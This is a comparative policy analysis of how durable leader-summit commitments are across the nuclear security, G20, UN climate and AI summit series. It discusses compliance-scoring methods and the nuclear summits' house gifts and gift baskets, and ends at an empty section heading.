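# Summit Series and Durable Commitments on Emerging Technology Risk: AI Safety, Nuclear Security, G20 and Climate Summits Compared

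## How leader summits work, and the four series compared

A summit series is a set of recurring meetings at which heads of state or government, or their envoys, make joint statements and promises on one subject or agenda. Governments have used the format to steer the world economy, negotiate on climate change, keep nuclear material away from terrorists and, since 2023, discuss advanced artificial intelligence. These problems cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. Some of the promises still shape laws or budgets ten years later, but many fade once the leaders who made them lose interest or leave office.

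Four summit series can help explain why some commitments last and others don't: the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016, the G20 leaders' summits, the UN climate conferences, and the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. They differ considerably in size, legal footing and subject, which limits how far lessons from one apply to the others.

### What leaders can do that officials cannot

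Officials settle most international business without any leader present, but each has authority only within their own department. A finance official speaks for the finance ministry, so a promise that affects both the budget and the police needs someone who can overrule both departments.

The G20, a club of large economies, ran into that limit in 2008. Its finance ministers and central bank governors had been meeting since 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. According to the German G20 presidency's *FAQs about the G20*, governments quickly saw that only the highest political level could coordinate the response to the much larger 2008 crisis, and heads of state and government took over the meetings. This is a member government's account, and nobody can know what the ministers would have managed alone.

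A summit also gives a leader's staff a deadline for finding something to announce. When US President Barack Obama convened the first nuclear security summit in Washington in 2010, heads of state or government led 38 of the 47 national delegations, and thirty countries announced specific measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) similarly claim in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the involvement of heads of state led AI companies to give safety a higher priority and strengthened their safety teams. This is plausible, but their paper is a policy briefing that drew on a workshop with past summit organisers, and they assert the effect without testing it.

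Nearly everything that leaders agree at such meetings is a political promise, which creates no legal duty. One reason is that a political promise needs no vote in any parliament, so it can be ready in time for the summit. A treaty binds a state only after ratification at home, which can fail even after a leader has signed. President Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, in 1998. The Senate opposed ratification, and Clinton's successor, George W. Bush, rejected the treaty, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

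The drawback of political promises is that a government can abandon one just by ceasing to act on it. The UN climate convention, by contrast, is a treaty, and a state that wants to leave must notify the UN secretary-general in writing and then wait a year. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 and so remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

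The same informality can be read more favourably. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Egel, 2016) describes these summits as part of a move away from standing institutions, whose members look for wording that everyone can accept, towards informal groupings where each state contributes what its circumstances permit. Political promises can also help lead to binding law. At the nuclear summits, leaders repeatedly urged one another to ratify an amendment to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, and by the last summit the amendment had enough ratifications to enter into force.

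### From the host's offer to the communiqué

A cycle begins when a government offers to be the host, the country that holds and chairs the summit. In the G20 and the climate conferences, the host's term in the chair is called the presidency. The next AI summit, in Geneva, shows how long this stage can take. On 25 June 2025 the Swiss government declared its intention to host and told two departments to start preparing with India, the host before it (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). By 28 January 2026 it had secured the money, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi summit in February (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). At New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin announced Geneva as the venue, with the United Arab Emirates to follow in 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026).

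The host then chooses a theme and appoints a team. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme of the 2027 Geneva AI Summit and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. Preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society will take place in the months before the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

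Each leader's personal representative, called a sherpa, negotiates the summit's results beforehand. Sherpas act for the participants, which are the states and international organisations that attend the summit and can endorse its result. G20 sherpas work through a full year. The United States took over the presidency on 1 December 2025 and first convened the sherpas on 15 and 16 December, according to Public TV English's *US holds first G20 Sherpa meeting without South Africa* (2025). They will meet for the last time from 10 to 12 December 2026 to resolve remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026). The leaders arrive in Doral, Florida, two days later.

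A summit produces a communiqué, also called a declaration, which is a joint text that all participants accept. Most of it is written before the leaders arrive. Three days before the Paris AI summit opened in February 2025, EU officials sent national delegations the closing statement with "XX countries" in place of the number of participants (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). A revised draft of the New Delhi declaration has the same gap (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). At Bletchley Park, the countries agreed their declaration on the first of the two days (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023).

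That leaves the leaders to settle perhaps one or two disputes and decide whether to sign. The host publishes the text, and a country volunteers to host the next summit. The Bletchley countries included a line in their declaration looking forward to another meeting in 2024.

### The four series

**Nuclear security summits.** Obama announced this series in April 2009 with the aim of securing all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. Leaders met in Washington in April 2010, Seoul in March 2012, The Hague in March 2014, and Washington again from 31 March to 1 April 2016. Forty-seven states attended the first summit, together with the heads of the UN, the EU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Attendance rose to 53 states and four organisations in 2012 and 2014, and Russia stayed away in 2016. The series was not based on a treaty, and its communiqués contained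 voluntary recommendations. States added "house gifts" (promises about their own actions) and, from 2012, "gift baskets" (joint promises by self-selected groups). The summits had a narrow focus on civil nuclear material that terrorists could turn into a weapon, with some attention to other radioactive sources from 2012 on.

**G20 leaders' summits.** Leaders first met in Washington in 2008, met twice a year in 2009 and 2010, and have held one regular summit a year since then. The members are 19 countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union, and each host invites other guests. The G20 is an informal forum with no permanent secretariat, and its decisions have no direct legal effect. The past and next hosts help the current one, an arrangement known as the troika, according to SAIIA, a South African foreign-policy institute. The agenda at first covered financial regulation, growth and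 trade, and later widened. By 2025 the sherpas oversaw 15 working groups, and ministers for the space economy had their own meeting, according to OMFIF's *Back to the future for America's G20 tenure* (2025), a sharply critical piece from a think tank on central banking.

G20 membership has become less settled over the last two years. The United States did not attend the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg (Fortune, 2025), and President Donald Trump then excluded South Africa during the United States' year as chair. South Africa was absent from the first sherpa meeting even though it was the outgoing chair, and it was still excluded a month before the Doral summit, according to Menéndez in *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*.

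**UN climate conferences.** These are meetings of the states that have joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty adopted in 1992 and in force since 1994. It has 198 parties, according to the United Nations' *UN Climate Change Conferences*. The conference, known as the COP (Conference of the Parties), is the treaty's highest decision-making body. It meets every year unless the parties decide otherwise, and its presidency rotates among five UN regions, according to the UNFCCC's *Conference of the Parties (COP)*. Delegates from 118 parties attended the first session in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, and the UNFCCC's *Climate Change Information Sheet 20* mentions ministers there but not heads of government. Leaders have attended some later sessions and left others to their ministers. Only 2020 passed without a conference, because of the pandemic, according to LSE.

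**AI summits.** The newest series began with a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU accepted the summit's declaration, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined them a year later. Seoul followed on 21 and 22 May 2024. China Daily reported that the leaders met by video and the ministers in person. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers', according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

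The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, brought in more than 1,000 people, whereas Britain had capped Bletchley at 100, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement (2025) lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61. The New Delhi summit, from 16 to 21 February 2026, had about 600,000 visitors, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from the Indian government's NeGD. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, and LatestLY (2026) reported that the total had reached 92 by March. Geneva is to host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027.

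The AI series has no treaty, charter or secretariat. Velasco and colleagues count the ability to keep meeting without a formal framework as a strength, but say this arrangement depends heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly. The gaps between meetings have grown every time, from under seven months to about nine, then twelve, then sixteen. The Bletchley summit was about the risk from "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Later hosts added topics such as energy, skills and access to computing.

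| Series | First meeting | Frequency | Participants | Legal basis | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security summits | Washington, April 2010 | Every two years; ended 2016 | 47 states, later 53 | None | Security of civil nuclear material |
| G20 leaders' summits | Washington, 2008 | Yearly since 2011 | 19 countries, EU, African Union, guests | None | Not fixed; finance and economy at the core |
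| UN climate conferences | Berlin, March 1995 | Yearly, except 2020 | 198 parties | Treaty in force since 1994 | Climate change |
| AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Irregular, 7 to 16 months apart | 28 countries and the EU, later 92 endorsers | None | Frontier AI risk, later AI in general |

The participant numbers count different things. The climate figure is the number of parties to the treaty, whether or not they send anyone, and the nuclear figure is the number of states that attended. For the AI summits, it is the number of endorsements, which can be much lower than attendance. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, and 58 countries signed.

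### Where the comparison is loose

The climate conferences fit least well. States attend because they joined a treaty, so a host cannot drop one as the United States has dropped South Africa from this year's G20. The treaty also keeps the work going when negotiations fail. At Antalya in Turkey in November 2026, the parties could not agree on the presidency's overall text, the "Antalya pact". The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU for threatening to walk out. The parties still adopted decisions on many other items, and under a draft rule of procedure some of the unfinished ones pass automatically to the next session. The AI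 summits have no such rule. So when a climate promise lasts, the treaty may deserve more credit than the summit.

The voluntary pledges that groups of countries make around the formal climate talks are a closer match for the AI summits than the talks themselves. At Antalya, around 80 countries signed up to a global target of drawing 35% of final energy consumption from electricity by 2035, much as groups of countries offered joint "gift baskets" at the nuclear security summits.

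The G20 is hard to compare with the other series because its agenda is so broad. Its members' average compliance covers promises on tax, farming and public health, so it is a poor guide to how they would treat promises about a single technology. The bank capital rules the G20 took up after 2008 are the closest thing on its agenda to the control of a shared risk.

The AI summits also differ in who has to act. A government that promises to give up its highly enriched uranium can generally order the shipment. Companies build most advanced AI systems, and a government can promise to test or regulate those systems only where its law applies to the developer. For this reason, Velasco and colleagues proposed bringing the leading AI companies into the core track of the summits, at least as observers. The difference is one of degree, since leaders at the nuclear summits also had to deal with private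 plant operators, and G20 promises on capital depend on banks. But many of the states that signed in Paris or New Delhi have no frontier developer within their jurisdiction, so they could promise little about frontier models even if they wanted to.

Finally, the four series differ in age. The oldest promise from an AI summit is 37 months old, so no one can yet say whether it will last a decade. The nuclear series ended more than ten years ago, and it is the only one of the four where it is possible to see what happened to the promises after the leaders stopped meeting.

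## What counts as a durable commitment, and how it is measured

Whether the nuclear summits or any other series succeeded depends on which of four measures is used. Compliance is whether participants did what they promised. Depth is whether the promise made them act differently than they otherwise would have. Effectiveness is whether the promise reduced the risk. Durability is whether someone is still carrying out the promise, or it has become part of a law or an institution, after the leaders or the series have moved on. People often confuse these measures, usually by treating a compliance figure as evidence of all four.

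The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is still in force and its parties have largely kept it, so it does well on durability and compliance. Its depth is in doubt. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite economists who concluded that the treaty mostly wrote down cuts that polluters were already willing to make. Most of the cuts came before ratification. The treaty's effectiveness is therefore also hard to judge. Emissions fell, which reduced the danger to the ozone layer, but if countries would have cut them anyway, the treaty made little difference. Those economists were writing in 1994, and the parties have tightened the treaty several times since, so the later versions may well be deeper than the original.

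Depth is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires guessing what would have happened without the promise. Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the promise with the situation on the day of signing, or with the trend of the years before, and admit that both are crude. The two comparisons can give different answers. If a country's emissions are already falling by 3% a year and its leader promises a 10% cut over five years, the promise looks like a real effort against today's level but requires nothing beyond the trend, which would cut emissions by about 14% anyway.

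### The depth objection

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, among them the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, reported that states generally keep their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes them for breaches. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administrations and events outside governments' control, and recommended help and openness over sanctions. Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply, but they argue from four premises that this is weak evidence about whether states would keep harder promises.

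1. States choose what to promise. Downs and colleagues compare them to school orchestras. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, finds few, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.
2. States rarely put much effort into negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to keep breaking. The agreements that exist are therefore mostly ones that states find easy to keep.
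3. The further a promise takes a state from its own preferences, the more the state gains by cheating. Downs and colleagues model two countries with 100% tariffs that agree to equal cuts, each threatening to raise its tariffs again if the other cheats. A threat lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Even a threat to raise tariffs forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%.
4. States are often unwilling or unable to punish one another that severely, so they settle for shallow promises.

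If the premises hold, states will comply at high rates under weak enforcement even if every deep promise would collapse without penalties. The compliance rate therefore doesn't show whether deep promises need penalties to last.

The historical evidence in the paper fits this fairly well. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at existing levels, and the second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. Governments that made steadily deeper promises on trade and European integration strengthened enforcement at the same time. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s shows what can happen to an ambitious promise without enforcement. Vague wording does not explain why Japan built a cruiser 20% heavier than it had announced, or why two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000.

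The objection matters more for summits than for treaties because summits have no penalties and their texts usually need everyone's agreement. A government that already tests frontier AI models, for example, loses nothing by promising to test them.

### Replies to the objection

Downs and colleagues concede that deep cooperation is possible without enforcement. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race had no enforcement provisions, yet one eliminated a whole class of missiles and another cut warheads by 40%. Downs and colleagues suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system was the main cause. They also grant that new technology, changing prices, domestic transitions and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Summits could therefore still help by spreading ideas, though the paper adds that nobody knows much about how to do this on purpose.

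Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international limit on oil discharges had little effect, and tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. The Chayes camp sees this as evidence of the value of a well-designed rule. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Both can be right, because an inspector can see whether a ship has a tank much more easily than whether it dumped oil at sea last month, and the penalty worked only because the check was easy.

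*Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) tries a more direct test on the G7, the smaller group of rich democracies, by comparing how often governments keep ambitious and unambitious promises. Among 21 promises from the 1996 summit, the 12 ambitious ones averaged 78% compliance and the nine unambitious ones 60%. For the 2025 summit, the paper reports 78% and 35%, but the second figure is misleading because the method halves the score of every unambitious promise. The original average was about 70%.

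On its face this contradicts the depth objection. I say "on its face" because Kirton measures ambition by the verb.

A promise to "adopt" or "promote" something counts as ambitious and a promise to "continue" it does not, whatever the government had already planned. The G7's 2025 promise to promote investment in quantum technology therefore counts as ambitious, though its members had good reasons to invest anyway. The test shows that bold wording does not lower compliance, but it does not measure depth, which is how much a promise changes what a government would have done otherwise.

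The second premise is also weaker for summits than for treaties. Leaders avoid promises they expect to break only if breaking them has serious consequences, and breaking a promise in a communiqué has few. *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, by the economists von Furstenberg and Daniels, scored the G7's early promises and found that they were not mainly safe ones. Leaders often promised results, such as lower inflation, and then fell well short. A summit text can therefore contain both shallow promises that governments keep and bold ones that they don't.

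Finally, depth can change after the signing. A promise to keep an AI safety institute open requires nothing of the government that has just founded it, but it may require a good deal of a successor that wants to close it. Measuring depth only on the day of signing misses this later depth, which is probably more important for durability.

### Why an unenforceable promise might still bind

There are at least four ways in which a promise without penalties could still affect what a government does.

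Reputation is the most familiar reason for leaders to keep their commitments. Leaders who meet repeatedly can remember who kept their word, and game theory predicts that they will learn to cooperate. Von Furstenberg and Daniels doubt that reputation has much effect at summits. In their view, leaders care more about winning over voters than about their credibility with one another, and promising something bold and failing can be politically safer than admitting that nothing can be done. A leader nearing the end of their time in office has even less reason to protect a reputation.

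A follow-up meeting with a fixed date gives officials a deadline, because their leader will want something to report. This works better if the summit text commits leaders to review the specific promise. The G20 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto, found that very few of the promises from the 2025 Johannesburg summit included any obligation to monitor and report on implementation.

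A civil servant who wants money for a programme can also cite a sentence that the prime minister has endorsed, which a finance ministry will find harder to dismiss than a memo. This depends on someone inside the government already wanting the policy, and otherwise the sentence will probably go unused.

Conversion into domestic law is the strongest of the four. Once a promise is in a statute, courts and regulators can enforce it, which a summit cannot do, and a new government has to repeal it instead of just neglecting it. Downs and colleagues describe this in Europe, where governments deepened their cooperation while letting European law take effect inside their own legal systems. A statute on AI also binds companies, which a communiqué cannot do. Laws can still be weakened. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and by November 2025 the EU was moving to delay parts of it.

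### How the Toronto groups score compliance

Most figures on summit compliance come from the G7 and G20 Research Groups in Toronto, which have scored the G7 since 1996 and the G20 since its first leaders' summit in 2008. After each summit they list every promise in the leaders' texts, choose a sample, and search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. For each sampled promise, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no compliance or for doing the opposite.

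The groups average these marks and usually convert the average, S, into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1). If 12 of 20 members comply fully with a promise, 5 comply partly and 3 do not comply, the average is (12 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.45. The percentage is then 50 × 1.45 = 72.5%, although only 60% of the members complied fully.

The score would be 0, or 50%, if all 20 members complied partly, or if ten complied fully and ten ignored the promise. A result of 50% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that half of the governments kept their promise.

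Several of the scoring rules are relevant to the depth objection. Under the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a member that had fulfilled a commitment before the summit gets full marks as long as it does not go back on it. If leaders promise to ratify a treaty, a country that ratified it ten years ago scores +1. Analysts also do not have to show that the summit caused the action. These rules are reasonable for measuring compliance, but they allow a completely shallow promise to score 100%. Other rules lower scores, such as the one that gives a member −1 if analysts search every source and find nothing.

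The Global Governance Program's analysts judge governments against the wording of their promises, not against what it would take to solve the problem. The program acknowledges that its scores therefore do not directly measure effectiveness.

### What the scores show

The most recent final report on the G20, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), assessed 13 of the summit's 174 promises and found average compliance of +0.40, or 70%, compared with a long-run G20 average of 71%. Brazil, the host, and the EU scored highest at 92%, and the United States lowest at 27%.

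The individual marks are more informative than the average. Of the 272 marks, 135, just under half, were for full compliance. The table below gives the totals for some of the promises.

| Promise from Rio | Full | Partial | None | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chains for clean energy | 18 | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| Transparency of digital platforms | 13 | 7 | 1 | 79% |
| Cuts in greenhouse gases | 9 | 10 | 2 | 67% |
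| Finance for poorer countries | 5 | 15 | 0 | 63% |
| Women's employment | 9 | 7 | 5 | 60% |
| Reform of global institutions | 4 | 14 | 3 | 52% |
| Aid to Gaza and Lebanon | 2 | 16 | 3 | 48% |
| All 13 promises | 135 | 112 | 25 | 70% |

Only five of the 20 members assessed fully kept their promise on finance for poorer countries, but it still scored 63%. The promise on women's employment scored slightly lower, although nearly twice as many members fully kept it, because five others did nothing.

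G7 scores are higher. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) puts compliance with 20 promises from the 2025 summit at 80%, down from 92% and 96% for the previous two summits. Four promises scored 100%, including those on biodiversity and border management, while a promise on a roadmap for trade in critical minerals scored 31%. The average over the G7's whole history is 78%. *G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit, puts compliance at 85% for energy and 70% for trade.

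Digital promises score a little below the G7 average and AI promises apparently well above it. *G7 France* gives 74% for 22 digital promises. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, gives 92% for promises on AI since 2018 and concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But the 92% rests on four promises. One, from 2019, scored 100%, but it was only to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and it is hard to see how a government could have failed to do that. Another concerned retraining workers. The two AI promises scored from 2025, on helping small firms adopt AI and using it in energy systems, each got 88%. None of these promises required a government to restrain or test a powerful model, so the figures are a poor guide to whether governments keep promises about AI risk.

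A score can also hold steady while an institution weakens. In a review of the G20's first cycle of presidencies, the South African Presidency (2025) reported that members agree the group has become less effective. A majority mentioned geopolitical tension, a growing agenda and too little continuity from year to year, though members still rated the group highly on financial policy and tax. The Rio summit's score of 70%, one point below the long-run average, does not reflect this decline. This may be because members were judging whether the G20 still takes on important problems, while the Toronto analysts were checking whether it kept its promises, regardless of their importance.

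### A stricter score from the G7's early years

Von Furstenberg and Daniels used a much harsher method in 1992. They took 209 promises that were specific enough to measure from the first 15 G7 summits, held between 1975 and 1989, and divided the change achieved by the change promised. If a country promised to raise its growth rate from 3% to 5% and reached 4%, it scored 0.5. If growth fell to 2%, it scored −0.5. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and excuses did not change them.

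The average was 0.317, meaning that governments delivered a little under a third of what they had promised. The Toronto formula, which would turn this score into 66%, doesn't apply because a zero on Toronto's scale means that the government got part of the way, while a zero on von Furstenberg and Daniels's scale means that nothing changed.

The two methods also count different things. Toronto analysts look mainly at what governments do, such as passing a law or funding a programme, while Von Furstenberg and Daniels looked at results. Of their 209 promises, 84 were about inflation, which governments only partly control, and those scored 0.222. Energy promises scored 0.668, and the seven on trade scored 0.758. The gap between "a third" and "70% or more" is therefore partly due to stricter scoring and promises that were harder to keep, and it doesn't prove that leaders have become more reliable.

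The average was still further above zero than chance would explain, so the promises carried some information about what would happen. The two economists declined to say whether the summits had prompted real effort or leaders were good at predicting changes that were coming anyway. This is the same depth problem that Downs and colleagues published their argument about four years later.

### Checking whether a promise lasts

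Neither method measures durability. The Toronto groups stop tracking a promise at the next summit, usually about a year later, and count a repeated promise as a new one. In Pittsburgh in 2009, the G20 promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies over the "medium term" but set no end date. The Toronto analysts read this as five or six years, and for the period after 2014 they give full marks only to members that have finished the phase-out or are about to. Leaders have kept repeating the promise, but many of their governments still pay the subsidies.

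A better check is to look several years later, preferably after a change of government, for something that no longer depends on the leaders who made the promise, such as a law in force, a budget line, a staffed office, or material that has left the country. This takes more work than scoring a communiqué, and depth and effectiveness still need separate checks. It works best for promises with a definite end point, which is one reason researchers have been able to count how many of the nuclear summits' pledges states carried out.

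## House gifts and gift baskets

The pledges from the nuclear security summits are easier to check than most summit promises because many named a single country, stock of material and date. They came in two forms, house gifts and gift baskets, which the organisers added alongside the communiqué.

House gifts, in which a single state made a promise about its own actions, came first. According to Cann, Davenport and Parker's *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016), the organisers of the 2010 Washington summit encouraged leaders to arrive with a specific step that their country would take or had recently completed. Chile announced that it had shipped out all its highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, and Ukraine promised to do the same. Gift baskets, which were joint promises by groups of states that chose to join, followed at the Seoul summit in 2012.

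Any of the 53 states could hold up the communiqué, so officials spent months refining the text and secured agreement with escape clauses such as "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible". In *2010 Nuclear Security Summit National Commitment Implementation*, Cann (2012) tracked only the national pledges because she found these clauses so hard to check. After the 2014 summit in The Hague, an official told the Arms Control Association's magazine that the communiqué had "required compromise", while the gift baskets let countries "go beyond the least common denominator".

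Unlike a treaty, a gift has no legal force. A leader announces it in front of other leaders and the press, and a government that drops it risks little more than embarrassment at the next summit. Cann, Davenport and Parker suggest that scepticism about treaties in Washington was one reason the Obama administration turned to voluntary pledges. Some gifts still contributed to legal commitments. By early 2016, for example, 26 participating countries had acted on national pledges to ratify the amendment on protecting nuclear material.

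### How states put the gifts together

Many house gifts were less spontaneous than the name suggests. Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for all four summits, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2026) that gifts often followed repeated approaches from US embassies and senior officials, who offered technical help or political encouragement. Ukraine's pledge came with US aid expected to exceed $60 million. Under a 2011 agreement between the two governments, the aid would help remove the uranium, convert reactors to safer fuel and build a new research facility.

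Gift baskets took more coordination. Any participant could propose one. The lead country drafted a text and presented it at one of the planning meetings, which set aside time for governments to take comments on their proposals and find supporters. Much of the work took place outside the formal preparations. For example, a British-led basket on protecting sensitive nuclear information listed four areas of work and 13 actions that signatories might take, such as following the IAEA's guidance on computer security at nuclear sites. Thirty-one states signed it at Seoul.

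Britain then kept the text open for more signatures and surveyed the signatories on what they had done. Israel joined in 2013. At a sherpa meeting in Bangkok in January 2014, Belgium and Romania announced that they would sign too, bringing the total to 34. The group also agreed there on how to report at the Hague summit two months later. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Williams, 2014) describes this history and that of the 12 other Seoul baskets.

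The only real requirement for a basket was that other countries support it, so baskets varied widely. The smallest had three signatories and the largest 35. Indonesia led a basket to develop a kit that would help governments turn nuclear security treaties into national law. It drafted the kit with VERTIC, a non-profit organisation, sent it to the 18 signatories for comment in August 2013 and met them that November. Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States used their basket to announce that they had finished more than a decade of work at a Soviet nuclear test site. More than half of the baskets at The Hague updated ones from Seoul, and in one case a country that had not signed the original took over as leader.

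States could also lead baskets or co-sponsor them. In 2016 Canada led two with other countries and co-sponsored 15 more, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada’s commitments to the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit ‘gift baskets’*.

### The record

Participants offered 13 gift baskets in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 18 in 2016. The 2016 figure comes from the official list, the Nuclear Security Summit's *2016 Gift Baskets* (2016), and matches the number in Bunn's *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2016). A chart in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, by Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), shows only 12 for that year. The 2014 count is also uncertain, because Contreras, in *Nuclear Security Summit Joint Commitments*, credits the United States alone with signing 16 joint statements. Contreras probably included some that others left out.

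Most importantly, states recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium between April 2010 and January 2016, according to Cann, Davenport and Parker. The number of countries holding such material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015.

The 1,500 kilograms are less than a tenth of one per cent of the world's stock, which the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) puts at roughly 2,000 tonnes of civilian and military material. But terrorists need only enough for one bomb, and the White House estimated that the material removed or diluted during the summit years would have been enough for more than 150. Eight fewer countries also held such material, which left fewer places to steal it from.

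Later publications sometimes make the fall look larger. Kutchesfahani and colleagues write that only 22 countries still hold weapons-usable material, "down from more than 50". The higher number is from an earlier peak, after the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied research reactors to their allies, so the summits did not cause the whole decline. Holgate still gives the number as 22 in 2026. If that figure is up to date, the number stopped falling shortly after the leaders stopped meeting. She adds that total holdings are still growing.

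### Ukraine's uranium

At the 2010 summit Ukraine promised to give up half of its highly enriched uranium by the end of that year and the rest by the next summit. It kept the material at research sites in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Sevastopol. In May 2010 a train took 56 kilograms of spent fuel to Russia, and in December five flights removed 50 kilograms of fresh fuel. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) reports that about two-thirds of the stock had gone by then. The remainder left in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit.

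Two years later, Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. The White House estimated that the uranium Ukraine had given up was enough for four bombs. If it had stayed in place, the Ukrainian government would have lost control of the part in Sevastopol, and the war would have made the rest more vulnerable to theft.

Ukraine's promise is probably the best single case for house gifts. It was specific enough to check, and no later Ukrainian government could easily reverse it. It is less clear how much credit the summit deserves, since the United States also offered money and a new research facility. In December 2010 Belarus also promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, and South Korea planned to invite it to the Seoul summit if it did. Despite the prospect of an invitation, Belarus dropped the promise in August 2011 after the United States imposed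 sanctions on Belarusian companies over political repression.

### Why the counts disagree

Four counts of the nuclear pledges are in circulation, and they differ mostly because they include different things.

| Count | What it covers | Number | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cann and colleagues, 2012 | Pledges made in 2010 by 30 states and the IAEA | 67 | About 80% by February 2012 |
| Cann and colleagues, 2016 | House gifts from 2010 | 60 | Over 90% by the Seoul summit |
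| White House, 2016 | National pledges from the first three summits | Over 260 | Over three-quarters |
| Kutchesfahani and colleagues, 2018 | Actions and pledges that states reported over all four summits | Over 935 | Not given |

The 2012 report used a White House summary of other countries' promises and the American national statement, which contained 12 more. Its text gives the total as "more than 60" commitments, and the itemised entries add up to 67. Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" hosting a training centre was the only pledge on which the researchers saw no progress.

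The 60 house gifts in the 2016 report are probably the pledges in the White House summary, without the American ones. Leaving those out doesn't fully explain the jump from 80% to over 90%, because the other countries' completion rate in the 2012 list was only slightly higher than the overall rate. Timing accounts for some of it. Ukraine, for instance, was still removing its uranium when the 2012 researchers finished their work in February. The higher figure may also come from governments' own accounts, whereas the 2012 researchers mostly checked public documents. Scoop, a New Zealand news site, reported that figure straight after the Seoul summit in a summary of what participants said about their own progress.

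The White House count covers a longer period and includes promises from 2014 that governments had had only two years to keep, so its rate of three-quarters is compatible with a higher rate for 2010. Participants made nearly 90 more national pledges in 2016, bringing the total for the four summits to about 350.

The figure of 935 is broader because it includes actions as well as commitments. Kutchesfahani and colleagues compiled it from the reports that states submitted to the summits and from other official statements. Algeria's entries include hosting several IAEA meetings and adding a master's course in nuclear security. A chart in the same publication shows about 370 national commitments across the four summits, close to the White House total. So 935 is a reasonable count of reported activity, but it is misleading as a count of promises. Holgate nevertheless uses it for "national commitments".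 Nobody has published a completion rate for it.

### Had governments planned it anyway?

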